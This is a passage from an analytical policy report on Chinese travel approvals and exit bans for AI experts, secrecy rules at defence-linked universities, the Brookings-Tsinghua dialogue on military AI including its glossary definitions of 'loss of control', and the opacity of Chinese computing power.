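Secrecy is given as a reason for the restrictions mainly in reports about DeepSeek. ForkLog quotes The Information as saying the ban was meant to stop leaks of information that "may constitute commercial or even state secrets". The Next Web, crediting Bloomberg, gives possible access to such secrets as the formal justification for the wider controls of 2026. But Bloomberg's report does not mention state secrets or private AI staff surrendering their passports. It cites the broader policy goal of "guarding against technology leaks". The Next Web may have applied the earlier account of DeepSeek to the later controls.

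The wording about DeepSeek is also looser than the legal test. A matter becomes a state secret only after an authority classifies it, so an engineer who "may" know a secret could know only commercial information.

China has long had a separate system for people known to hold state secrets. The State Secrets Law requires staff in classified posts to get approval before leaving the country, and restricts their travel for a period after they leave the post. Employers grade these staff by how much secret material they handle. Staff in this system know they are in it and have some idea which of their knowledge is secret, but an AI researcher whom an agency has judged "strategically important" may have no such guidance.

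State-owned enterprises have long held the passports of senior executives and Communist Party officials, and travel limits have for years covered prominent university researchers and nuclear scientists, according to ThePrint. In 2026, these controls were extended to private firms.

A third mechanism is a formal exit ban. A State Council regulation in force since 15 September 2026 lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop a citizen from leaving China if the person has broken export control, technology trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Under Article 6, the authority must give the person written reasons and explain how to seek redress, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. The full text is in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

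| | Staff in classified posts | AI staff under the 2026 approvals | People under a technology exit ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the limit | The post involves state secrets | Agencies judge the person important to the country | The person broke rules and may endanger industrial or technological security |
| Who decides | The departments responsible for approving such travel | Unnamed government agencies | The commerce ministry or another central department |
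| Published basis | State Secrets Law | None known | Article 4 of the 2026 regulation |
| What the person learns | The employer explains the duties | Agencies inform people individually | Written reasons, with exceptions for security and criminal cases |

Huiyi Song and Chenxi Guan, writing for the law firm Han Kun, argue that the regulation creates no new system of exit approval and that nobody may lose the right to leave merely because of their occupation or employer. By contrast, the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC (2026), in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定*, considers the relevant article of the regulation a clear basis for exit bans on national security grounds, even where nobody has broken a specific export rule.

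Song and Guan's reading is closer to the text, which applies the technology ban only if there has been a violation. Under either reading, the regulation does not explain the approvals Bloomberg described four months earlier. Song and Guan also distinguish an employer's travel approvals and custody of passports from a ban that border officers enforce. The distinction matters in court, but an engineer whose employer holds their passport still cannot travel abroad.

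### Secrecy and the other motives

The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had two reasons for keeping AI experts at home. They feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about the country's progress, and that a foreign government might detain an executive to use as a bargaining chip. The second fear had a precedent, since Canada had detained a Huawei executive at Washington's request during the first Trump administration. It would also explain why the early advice singled out the United States and its allies.

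Foreign recruiters are another concern. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* cites Meta's offers of $100 million bonuses to hire AI experts. The Canadian newspaper text reprinted in *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) attributes the AI travel curbs to fear of poaching, but it describes engineers as "prevented" from travelling, which goes further than Bloomberg's report.

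Companies can leave China too. Manus, an AI firm founded in China, moved to Singapore, and Meta then bought it for $2 billion. Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase, and the Financial Times reported that the authorities barred two Manus co-founders from leaving China during their investigation. Bloomberg's sources said the AI travel approvals were not necessarily linked to this case. But The Next Web reports that in late April 2026 Chinese agencies told leading AI firms, including Moonshot AI and ByteDance, not to accept American capital without clearance. The limits on investment and travel came within a few weeks of each other, which suggests a general effort to keep the industry in China.

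The family rule is the best evidence that secrecy was not the only aim. An executive's child is unlikely to know how an unreleased model performs, but an executive whose family also needs permission to travel will find it harder to emigrate. SecurityLab makes a similar point about the difficulty of relocating. Asia Times describes comparable pilot measures in the rare-earth industry, introduced after foreign companies recruited senior staff. Core employees' relatives must apply well before going abroad, and some staff may not join similar foreign companies for three years after leaving. The pilots also put digital watermarks in internal documents to detect leaks, so the authorities were trying both to protect secrets and to retain staff.

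The motives of retaining staff and protecting secrets overlap because an engineer who joins a foreign laboratory takes knowledge along. Retention explains more of what is known about the 2026 approvals, including why people were selected by importance and why families were covered. Secrecy better explains the 2025 measures, given the debriefings and DeepSeek's concern about confidential information. DeepSeek releases its models openly, as The Decoder observes, but its staff also know about unreleased models and future plans.

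The controls could backfire. Bloomberg's report warned that ambitious engineers might go abroad earlier in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict. In *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, Nusca (2026) quotes Damien Ma, director of Carnegie China, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for retaining talent.

### Who still comes to the table

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the clearest case of a named person not attending. Timsina, citing the Wall Street Journal, does not link his refusal to an official instruction. According to the same report, another founder of a major Chinese AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing. Neither case shows what happened to the engineers who build and test models, and none of the reports on the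 2026 approvals names anyone officials stopped from attending a safety meeting.

There is little other evidence on company attendance. An Alibaba research director has taken part in Track II talks, so the company has had some contact with international dialogue, but this doesn't show that its model developers travel. Tsinghua scientists signed the statement from the IDAIS meeting in London in April 2026, so university experts were still joining international safety work a month before Bloomberg's report. Nobody appears to have published a list of which Chinese developers sent technical staff to international summits, safety meetings and research conferences in 2025 and 2026.

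Low attendance by company researchers at international dialogues would be hard to attribute to travel approvals, because Concordia AI found in 2024, before the reported measures at DeepSeek, that dialogues drew relatively few company representatives. Measuring the effect of the approvals would require comparing the same meetings over several years and knowing who was invited, who applied to travel and who was too busy.

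Chinese participants do not need exit approval to attend meetings in China, and IDAIS, the digital economy dialogue and the Track 1.5 Dialogue all met there in 2025 or 2026. However, the industry figures named from the digital economy delegation came from the chip sector, and the published summary of the Track 1.5 meeting mentions officials and think tanks, not AI laboratories. The meetings maintained contact, but there is no good evidence that they replaced conversations with the engineers who could no longer travel freely.

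The approvals may also affect what people say while abroad. Under the 2025 advice, a returning executive had to tell the authorities whom they had met. Someone who expects such questions and will need permission again next year has a reason to avoid remarks that would be awkward to report. With family restrictions, they may fear for a child's study abroad as well as their own next trip. HRIC (2026), a monthly review by Human Rights in China, records a phrase that spread online after the May report and new limits on overseas investing: "money can't get out, and neither can people". If researchers see the approvals as a near-total ban, some may decline invitations without applying.

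When an agency lets an engineer attend a conference abroad, it has not cleared the engineer's unpublished test results for disclosure, though a foreign host could easily assume it has. Song and Guan advise companies to set "clearly defined information boundaries" before staff go abroad and to consider whether even spoken remarks could transfer controlled technology. An engineer who follows that advice would arrive with a list of permitted subjects and might have to refuse a question about a safety failure because nobody had thought to list it.

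## The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and the discussion of military AI

Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a Track II dialogue between American and Chinese experts on AI in weapons and military decisions. Some of the Chinese participants are likely to know state secrets on this subject. None of the 14 people on CISS's first glossary team was listed as working for an AI company, so travel approvals for company staff matter less here than limits on what members can say once they meet.

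### Founders, members and meetings

Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) records a public event at which several members described the dialogue's origins. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, said that Tsinghua held a session on AI at its World Peace Forum in July 2019. Brookings then proposed a bilateral dialogue to Fu Ying, who chaired CISS, and the first round took place that October. Fu led the dialogue with John Allen, then president of Brookings and a former commander of US forces in Afghanistan, according to the South China Morning Post. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue for Brookings, said the founders feared that two countries building up military AI without talking could end up in a conflict neither wanted.

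Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, later took over the American delegation. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the meetings, which took place in neutral countries. The teams met online during the pandemic. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025, and the next three were in Munich in February 2025, Dubai that November and Munich again in February 2026. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, still counted 14 rounds in June 2026, and neither host appears to have announced another since.

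Xiao Qian said the Chinese side draws on nearly 30 experts, not all of whom attend each time. The glossary team listed in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) included two professors at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, and two retired senior colonels who had worked at the National Defense University. These four are the members most likely to have handled military secrets, and would be the most at risk if they misjudged what they could say.

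### How members discuss weapons without classified facts

Meserole said the two sides agreed at the start to keep the talks private and published nothing about them for a few years. He thought that dinners and side conversations built personal trust, which helped when the pandemic forced the meetings online.

Before the early rounds, each side also wrote memos for the other. Meserole thought the most valuable were those on how AI fails. If a country thinks its rival does not understand these dangers, it may expect the rival to rush unsafe weapons into service, and may then feel pressure to cut corners itself. The memos weakened the case for cutting corners by showing each side that the other did understand. An expert can show this understanding without mentioning a real weapon, since much of the knowledge about why AI systems fail is in published research.

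The glossaries also rely on published material. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions their own governments' agencies had published and did not try to agree on shared ones. At the 12th round they proposed 20 terms about AI risk, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

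Each side publishes its own glossary. The American one, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), draws on US government publications where possible, but its definitions are not official. The Chinese team used a 2011 dictionary of military terms, national technical standards and a 2022 Chinese working paper for the United Nations. Using this material should carry little legal risk for the Chinese members, because it is already lawfully public. Publishing separately also lets each institution review its own text without having to clear the other's. The hosts, however, say they use parallel glossaries because these help each side understand what the other means.

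Some of the differences matter for secrecy. The American definition of transparency concerns how much information people can get about an AI system. The Chinese definition is similar but adds that transparency must not harm national interests. A Chinese member could therefore support transparency in principle and still refuse to describe a particular system.

The teams also define "meaningful human control" of weapons differently. The Chinese experts note that the phrase is not an official military term, and take it to mean that a person confirms critical steps, such as verifying a target and launching a strike. The American definition also requires the person to have enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful. Giving an operator two seconds to approve a target might meet the Chinese definition but probably not the American one.

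Invented scenarios let members go further. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who wrote many of them, made sure that nobody could tell whether the country in a scenario was China or the United States. Even the first set included AI and nuclear weapons, and members found they could discuss them. Later, when they met in person, Chinese and American members played on the same teams. The two delegations also took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider said the differences between their proposals showed which dangers each side feared most. Members could therefore learn about each other's private judgements even though every fact in the scenarios was invented.

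The members also sort dangers into general categories. In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an American member lists three kinds of technical failure that could start a military crisis: errors that people can identify, errors that they cannot, and distorted signals. The paper separately lists ways governments might use AI to disrupt or destroy something, deliberately or by accident.

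It is harder to decide which of these dangers to deal with first. Sisson considers three methods:

- **Risk**, calculated as probability × seriousness. There is no accepted way to estimate the probability.
- **Volume**, meaning the number of foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system could cause a crisis. Nobody can foresee them all.
- **Maturity**, meaning how soon a technology will be ready for military use. This relies on forecasts that need constant updating.

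Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member, replied that there is too little data on real military AI failures to calculate probabilities, and that maturity may be the most practical measure. Maturity is also the measure closest to state secrets. Members can estimate readiness from published research, but someone who knows the actual schedule could disclose a secret just by correcting a colleague's estimate.

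### Risk tiers and "loss of control"

The most recent rounds have covered advanced AI in general as well as weapons. More than 30 members met in Dubai on 15 and 16 November 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). They discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what "loss of control" means. They also ran two scenario exercises, one on threats from non-state actors and one on AI systems that behave inconsistently.

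More than 40 members attended the 14th round in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026) reports that they returned to risk tiers and loss of control, and discussed how AI affects nuclear and biological security. Neither announcement gives the proposed tiers, the plots of the scenarios or the points on which members disagreed.

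The two definitions of "loss of control" are public, however. Li Qiang, a military law scholar, wrote the Chinese one in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Tsinghua CISS posted it on 20 January 2026, and Brookings added one term, probably "loss of control", to its own glossary the same day.

| | American glossary | Chinese glossary |
|---|---|---|
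| Definition | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system | The system does not pursue the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |
| Causes or forms | Misalignment (the system's goals differ from people's), deception, self-improvement and self-replication | Mismatched goals, failures in managing resources and drifting behaviour; also extremists using AI to learn how to make weapons of mass destruction |
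| Basis | No source cited | A Chinese AI safety framework, a white paper on AI agents and comparisons with international law |

Under both definitions, a system is out of control if people can no longer oversee it, but the Chinese term is broader. Suppose a drone selects the wrong target but returns when its operator recalls it. This would be a loss of control under the Chinese definition, because the drone did not do what people intended, but not under the American one, because the operator could still direct it. The Chinese entry also covers a terrorist who gets weapons advice from a chatbot, which the American definition does not mention. If the two governments promised to report every "loss of control" without noticing this difference, they would expect reports of different events.

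Neither entry names a real system or incident, so a reader cannot learn which Chinese or American weapons an operator can stop after launch, how quickly the operator must act, or how often the stop command has failed in tests. Li suggests borrowing a legal test under which a state has "effective control" of a group's actions only if there is proof that it ordered them. Applying this test to a military AI system would require records of the orders given to it, which would normally be secret. The members were still clarifying the term in Munich three weeks after CISS posted its definition.

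In the June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, Sun wrote that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term. He advised the two countries to build on principles they already share before moving to detailed military talks or technical cooperation. He also suggested breaking nuclear weapons systems down into steps, such as deployment and decision-making, to find where AI creates risks. Scholars could do this for a hypothetical system, but only the governments could say which steps they have automated.

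### Whether the dialogue influenced governments

Members' main example of their influence is the agreement between presidents Biden and Xi in Lima in November 2024 on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Kahl said the dialogue's members had agreed on this aim and were proud that the presidents had endorsed it. The timing is consistent with such influence, since Brookings had reported a very similar understanding among the members before the first official AI talks in May 2024.

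But the timing also fits other explanations. The US government had already committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the dialogue did not need to persuade it. Officials from the two countries had also discussed AI directly in Geneva. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, call the results of official talks modest and treat the nuclear agreement as the most significant advance.

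Ryan Hass, who takes part in the dialogue for Brookings, was more critical of the Geneva meeting. On a Brookings podcast in July 2026, he called it "shambolic" because the two sides had arrived with different expectations. If he is right, the meeting alone is less likely to have produced the agreement, although the governments had six more months to negotiate through other channels.

Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, credited the glossary for the agreement. This is less convincing, because Brookings published its glossary in August 2024, after the members had reached their understanding on nuclear weapons. The glossary might still have helped officials afterwards, but Forrest offered no evidence that they used it.

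The dialogue may have helped to persuade Beijing, since its Chinese members include well-connected scholars and former officers. The newsletter aisafetychina notes that the views of Chinese experts such as Xiao Qian are not official policy but help shape the domestic debate. An article on China-US Focus says that Track II talks laid an important foundation for direct talks between the governments. None of this shows that Chinese officials changed their position because of the dialogue, and proof would be hard to find because governments can disown unofficial talks.

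The members' agreements do not bind governments either. By spring 2024, the members had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under suitable human oversight. Both governments later declined to join an international declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. They may have accepted those principles and objected to something else in the declaration, so their decision is weak evidence that the dialogue lacked influence. The dialogue probably helped prepare the nuclear agreement, but the public evidence does not show that the presidents needed the dialogue to reach it.

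### What sceptics doubt

Kahl described the dialogue's teams as consistent over the years, and Xiao Qian said the experts had built trust among themselves. But trust among a few dozen regular members may not extend to the people who run weapons programmes. Camp and Bachman, who work at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, recommend bringing more scientists and technical experts into unofficial talks generally. The Chinese glossary team included a professor of intelligent science from a military university, but such technical experts may have the least freedom to speak.

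Sceptics also suspect that Chinese members mostly repeat official positions, and the glossary partly supports this suspicion. Its entry on autonomous weapons comes from China's UN working paper, which calls for a ban on "unacceptable" weapons. The paper defines these by five features, one of which is that nobody can stop the weapon once it is activated. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover very little. However, the glossary uses official texts by design, so it is a poor guide to what members say in private.

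Chinese members do disagree in public on less sensitive subjects. At the January 2025 event, Lu Chuanying said that current methods would not lead to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses human abilities in all areas. Xiao Qian replied that Chinese experts were fiercely divided and that some strongly believed it was coming. This exchange suggests that members can speak for themselves about scientific forecasts, but it doesn't show whether they could criticise a Chinese weapon.

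Sceptics got better evidence from the same event when a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI differed. Nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that no member could speak for either military, and that the United States had published policies on military AI while the members were still waiting for comparable Chinese statements. China had published some general positions by then, including a 2021 paper, cited by Lonergan, which warned that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation. But the American glossary can quote a Pentagon directive that sets rules for the US military's own autonomous weapons, whereas the Chinese one relies on general principles for all countries.

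Members have little way of checking what they hear. Lu said governments had spent years discussing responsible behaviour in cyberspace but, without the technology to verify it, ended up accusing each other of breaking the rules. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, argued that arms control was not yet a suitable model for AI, partly because the necessary data did not exist.

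Chinese secrecy laws are only part of this problem. In his reply to Sisson, Kahl explained that an observer can hardly tell a drone with AI software from one without it, and that giving an observer enough access to check could expose weaknesses and raise fears of espionage. These obstacles would remain even if China relaxed its laws, because the American military also keeps its software secret. Kahl therefore suggested that the two countries exchange their principles for testing military AI and describe their "processes (not code)".

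The members usually explain their methods by citing low trust, unclear terms and political tension, and rarely mention secrecy law. Xiao came closest to doing so in September 2026, when she wrote that experts need places to compare methods without exposing themselves or their institutions to unintended "political, regulatory, or reputational consequences". She also said that researchers should not have to worry that attending would make future travel harder. She did not say which country's rules she meant, and American restrictions on Chinese researchers could cause the same worry.

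## Defence-linked universities and military AI research

Two members of the Chinese glossary team in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue came from the National University of Defense Technology, which reports to the Central Military Commission. Other Chinese experts on military AI work at defence-linked universities, which are outside the armed forces but have close ties to them or to the defence industry. Chinese rules limit what some of these researchers may tell foreigners, and American and allied rules restrict foreign collaboration with them.

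### What makes a university defence-linked

The best-known group of defence-linked universities is the "Seven Sons of National Defence": Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University. Murphy (2024) explains in *The Seven Sons of National Defense* that all seven answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology rather than the education ministry. The industry ministry oversees the defence industry as well as civilian telecommunications and software. It funds the seven universities, helps appoint their presidents and party secretaries, and sends officials to their leadership meetings.

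This arrangement comes from the Soviet model that China copied after 1949, in which each ministry ran its own universities. A 1999 reform ended it for most universities, but the Seven Sons were among the exceptions. Their ministry also supervises SASTIND, the agency for defence science and industry, which said in 2016 that it focused its support for higher education on these "military engineering universities". Murphy could not establish what this support was.

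Supervision by this ministry does not make every project military. Murphy considers the Seven Sons among the hardest Chinese universities for a foreign partner to assess, and advises looking at the particular project, person and field.

Other universities do defence work too. The *China Defence Universities Tracker*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), covers more than 180 institutions. ASPI rates the risk of working with each one based on its defence laboratories, defence research topics, industry partnerships, supervision by the industry ministry, and past involvement in espionage or export control violations. It rates Harbin Institute of Technology "very high risk", partly because of its top-secret credentials and many defence laboratories. An older article in ASPI's The Strategist, *China's military–civil fusion policy has far-reaching implications for universities*,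 reported that Harbin's spending on defence research nearly matched the Australian government's, and that the Seven Sons sent a third of their graduates to the defence sector.

The "credentials" are secrecy certificates, which institutions need for classified weapons research. A 2016 national measure governs them, and universities outside the Seven Sons have adopted it. Beijing University of Chemical Technology, for example, cites it as a basis for its own secrecy rules. ASPI lists Peking University, a civilian university, as holding credentials for work at the "secret" level, the middle of China's three classification levels.

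### What certification means for a researcher

The university holds the certificate, but the strictest duties fall on the people it designates as holders of secrets. Harbin Institute of Technology, for example, has one set of rules for classified graduate students and another for staff. The student rules date from 2017, implement national rules of 2016, and appeared in the university's 2021 student handbook.

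A doctoral student at Harbin who wants to join a classified project, such as one on how drones recognise targets, must apply before starting the research. The supervisor, who must also be a designated holder of secrets, reviews the application, the department approves it, and the student signs a secrecy pledge. The student may normally handle only confidential material, the lowest of the three levels of secrecy. Harbin does not designate master's students as holders of secrets.

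Under trial rules from 2018, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics also requires applicants for classified projects to undergo an examination and a background check that covers their contacts with foreigners. It rejects anyone with foreign residence rights or a spouse from outside mainland China. The projects therefore tend to exclude the people with the strongest personal ties abroad, who might otherwise be natural participants in an international dialogue.

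Once designated, the Harbin student has at least 15 hours of secrecy training a year and must follow rules on most contact with foreigners:

- **Travel.** The graduate school keeps the student's passport. For a trip abroad, the department gives its opinion, and the graduate school and the international office decide. The student attends a briefing and signs another pledge before leaving, then returns the passport within a week of coming home and reports in writing on how they followed the secrecy rules. A student who plans to stay abroad for six months or more must first leave classified work.
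- **Meetings in China.** If foreigners will take part in an academic event, the student needs the supervisor's approval, a reminder talk and a registration form that the department signs. A student who attends several such events in a year without submitting papers fills in the form only once, but must still report each event.
- **Publication.** The supervisor and the department's classification officer must approve every paper, and any other public information about the student's research.

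Holding a dialogue in Beijing instead of Geneva would spare this student the passport procedure, but not the approval for meeting foreigners.

In a classified thesis examination, the examiners sign secrecy pledges, and the student may not cite secrecy to avoid their normal questions. If the student really cannot answer a question, the university records it for a later committee to review. Foreign experts at a safety dialogue have signed no such pledge, so a designated researcher who is used to answering freely in a classified examination has to be more guarded with them.

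Some duties continue after the classified work ends. At Harbin, students hand back all classified material and sign a further pledge, and their department tracks where they go to work. A cooling-off period follows, which Nanchang Hangkong University (not one of the Seven Sons) sets at a minimum of one, two or three years, depending on which of three grades of secret-holder the person was. Nanchang's rules cover research staff and managers as well as students.

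In Nanjing, former secret-holders may not work for foreign organisations, including their offices in China, during this period, or provide them with consulting or other services. This would rule out a paid advisory role on a foreign think tank's AI safety project. It is less clear whether speaking unpaid at a dialogue counts as a service.

The Nanjing rules also affect who joins private AI companies. In principle, classified students may take jobs only with state bodies, defence firms or mainly publicly owned enterprises. A student who wants to work for a private developer must stop classified research a year before graduating and complete the cooling-off period before leaving the university. The secrets the student knows should therefore be older by the time they join the company, but they would still have a lasting duty not to reveal them.

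Researchers without this designation face a lighter check. A September 2025 guide from Beijing Institute of Technology's secrecy office describes a procedure for books and papers in general. The first author gets a signature from their unit's classification officer and uploads the full text with the names of all authors, including those from elsewhere. The secrecy office reviews the submission, and the author can then download a numbered certificate. Journals may also want proof. On a form on a Chinese radar journal's website, the first author's employer certifies that the text, charts, data, algorithms and publicity material contain nothing classified.

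If a foreign colleague asks about a failed experiment that was left out of a paper cleared for publication, nobody has reviewed the researcher's answer. Researchers used to having their work cleared line by line may prefer to repeat what they have published, which a listener could mistake for evasiveness.

### What outsiders can learn from public sources

The Chinese military buys much of its AI through public tenders, so outsiders can study its suppliers without asking anyone in China to reveal a secret. Three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) awarded between January 2023 and December 2024 (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*).

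According to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US*, 1,560 organisations won at least one of these contracts, but only 338 won more than one. McFaul and colleagues found that established defence suppliers still led, but that newer companies and universities without a traditional defence role also mattered. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, one of the original Seven Sons in 1961 before it left the group, won 14 public contracts for AI-related systems in those two years. One was for tracking fast-moving targets, and another was for making drone swarms more sensitive to changes in radio frequencies.

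A 2026 CSET study looked at what the PLA asked for in procurement documents instead of who won the contracts. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the requests covered drone swarms, tools for making deepfakes and systems for autonomous decision-making. Such requests are good evidence of what military units wanted, but weaker evidence that anyone built it, and they don't show whether the products worked.

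The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* drew on procurement records and articles from military institutions. It found that private firms led state-owned ones in supplying the PLA with tools based on DeepSeek's models. Researchers at military institutions often wrote about possible uses, and some pilot projects had begun. Because DeepSeek releases its models with open weights, suppliers can build these tools without the company's help. DeepSeek's engineers may therefore know little about how the military uses their models, even if foreign counterparts assume they do.

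These studies give dialogue participants public facts to discuss, including some about military projects. A Chinese scholar can repeat a published award notice with little legal risk, but compiling thousands of them is riskier for someone at a certified university because of the duty to protect combined data. An American researcher can compile and publish the same notices, so the American participants may arrive with a better overview of China's public military contracts than the Chinese scholars feel able to offer.

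Public sources are weakest on the facts that matter most for safety. A contract notice can identify the buyer and the supplier, but it does not show how often the system picks the wrong target or what happens when its radio link fails. Classified purchases do not appear in public notices at all. Journals and patents also have gaps, because researchers doing classified work publish less. Harbin's chemical engineering committee, for example, lets a student with a classified thesis count a defence report or defence patent as one of the papers required for a doctorate, and a count of the laboratory's public papers and patents would miss these.

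Foreigners' access to Chinese academic sources has also narrowed. In April 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese database of journals and theses, suspended many foreign subscribers' access to dissertations and conference papers. Researchers could still find enough procurement notices for large studies of the period up to the end of 2024, but those studies provide little information about how the PLA used the much stronger models of 2026.

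### American and allied restrictions

By November 2024 all of the Seven Sons were on the US Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which Americans may not export specified items without a licence. Murphy also describes a May 2020 proclamation by President Trump that restricted visas for Chinese citizens who had studied, worked or done research at an organisation supporting "military-civil fusion", China's policy of linking civilian and military technology. Undergraduates are exempt, but the US government otherwise has broad discretion over whom the proclamation affects. An earlier CSET study concluded that it probably covered the Seven Sons.

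Neither measure forbids conversation. The Entity List controls exports. The proclamation covers visas for study and research, so it does not by itself stop a Beihang professor from attending a two-day meeting in Washington. It does make longer visits difficult, including research stays in which scientists get to know each other well. It also applies to former students, so someone who left a listed university years ago for a civilian job could still have trouble getting a visa.

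Britain relies more on persuasion. Strider's *From Innovation to Weaponisation* (2025) found that British organisations had published scientific papers with more than 50 institutes linked to the PLA, and that British safeguards still depended largely on voluntary compliance. Strider sells information about research security risks, so it has a commercial reason to stress them, but the joint papers are public and others can check the count. In the United States, a research security group's report, CRSI (2026), listed Chinese defence laboratories and their foreign collaborations, including critical-risk cases and federally funded research.

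Universities abroad may go further than the law requires. ASPI describes its ratings as a tool for decisions and "not a blacklist". But an administrator who has an hour to decide whether to accept a visitor from Harbin may not look beyond the "very high risk" rating, even if the visitor studies how to make medical AI more reliable. In *China is using the private sector to advance military AI*, CSET researcher Sam Bresnick saw a similar tendency in Washington's choice between wider sanctions and limited cooperation. He said there was momentum behind "the sledgehammer approach because it's easy".

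### Whether safety talks lose expertise

The Chinese and foreign restrictions often affect different people. A computer scientist at Harbin who has never joined a classified project does not have to follow the rules for designated secret-holders, but foreign hosts may still avoid anyone from Harbin. An engineer with classified projects at Tsinghua may be welcome abroad but have far more information to keep secret. Someone with a classified post at Harbin faces both kinds of restriction.

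Tsinghua has classified projects. Its 2021 rules on classified theses cover students whose research draws on classified projects inside or outside the university, and bring those on internal projects into its system for managing secret-holders. A foreign organiser therefore cannot avoid state secrets simply by inviting Tsinghua instead of Beihang, though this does not suggest that the Tsinghua scholars in the Brookings dialogue or IDAIS do classified work. The difference between the two groups of universities may also be shrinking. *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker*, published in The Strategist, reports that dozens of leading Chinese universities have deepened their research partnerships with state-owned defence manufacturers.

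Safety talks probably lose the most expertise when they concern military AI, though there is no direct evidence of how much they lose. Engineers who test autonomous weapons know which failures occur in practice, and published research is a poor substitute for that experience. They could not describe a classified test, but they could tell colleagues that an invented scenario was unrealistic or that a proposed safeguard would be useless in the field. Even such a correction could give away a secret. Some people from military institutions take part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, so the loss is not total.

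Excluding the Seven Sons probably matters less for talks on frontier AI. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose staff also face travel controls, have much of the relevant knowledge, and scientists from Tsinghua already attend. The exclusion would matter more if researchers at Beihang or Harbin were doing important work on subjects such as keeping AI agents under human control, because a foreign host who screens by university would exclude them even when Chinese law allowed them to speak.

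## What is known about Chinese AI computing power

Compute matters to safety talks because it is a rough guide to a developer's next models and one of the few parts of AI development that outsiders could check. Only a few companies make advanced chips, and the largest data centres are visible from space.

Suppose two governments agreed to notify each other of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report. A developer with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would need about 290 days to reach that threshold. An inspector could conclude that a 60-day run had stayed below it, but only if the inspector knew about all the developer's chips.

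### Three reasons for silence

Chinese companies and laboratories have three reasons not to talk about their computing power. Secrecy law can apply, although it is unclear whether it covers a private company's chip count. Disclosing the information may also reveal chips that reached China in breach of US export controls, or help a competitor.

Export controls create a different risk from secrecy law, because the holder of a smuggled chip may have broken no Chinese law. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the American research group Epoch AI, notes that selling controlled chips is legal within China. The risk comes from the US government, which can prosecute suppliers, sanction the buyer or close the smuggling route. A company may also want to hide American chips from its own government. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing told Chinese technology companies to use hardware from Nvidia,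 the leading American AI chip designer, only in their overseas operations.

The table gives the reason that best fits each kind of fact, judging by the legal tests and by what developers have published.

| Fact | Most likely reason for silence |
|---|---|
| Number of chips in a military or other classified cluster | Secrecy law |
| A ministry's unpublished count of the country's chips | Secrecy law |
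| Type and supplier of restricted American chips | US export controls |
| Location of computing power rented abroad | US export controls, because Washington could ban the arrangement |
| Chip-hours used to train a released model | Commercial advantage, and export controls if the figure would reveal restricted chips |
| Total chips owned and planned purchases | Commercial advantage |
| Failure rates of Chinese-made chips | Commercial advantage, and secrecy law if a classified project recorded them |

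### The supercomputer rankings

China's supercomputing centres became less open before its AI companies did. The twice-yearly TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a very large set of linear equations. Operators choose whether to submit their machines. Chinese machines held first place from June 2013 until June 2018, and in November 2019 China had 228 of the 500 entries, almost twice as many as the United States.

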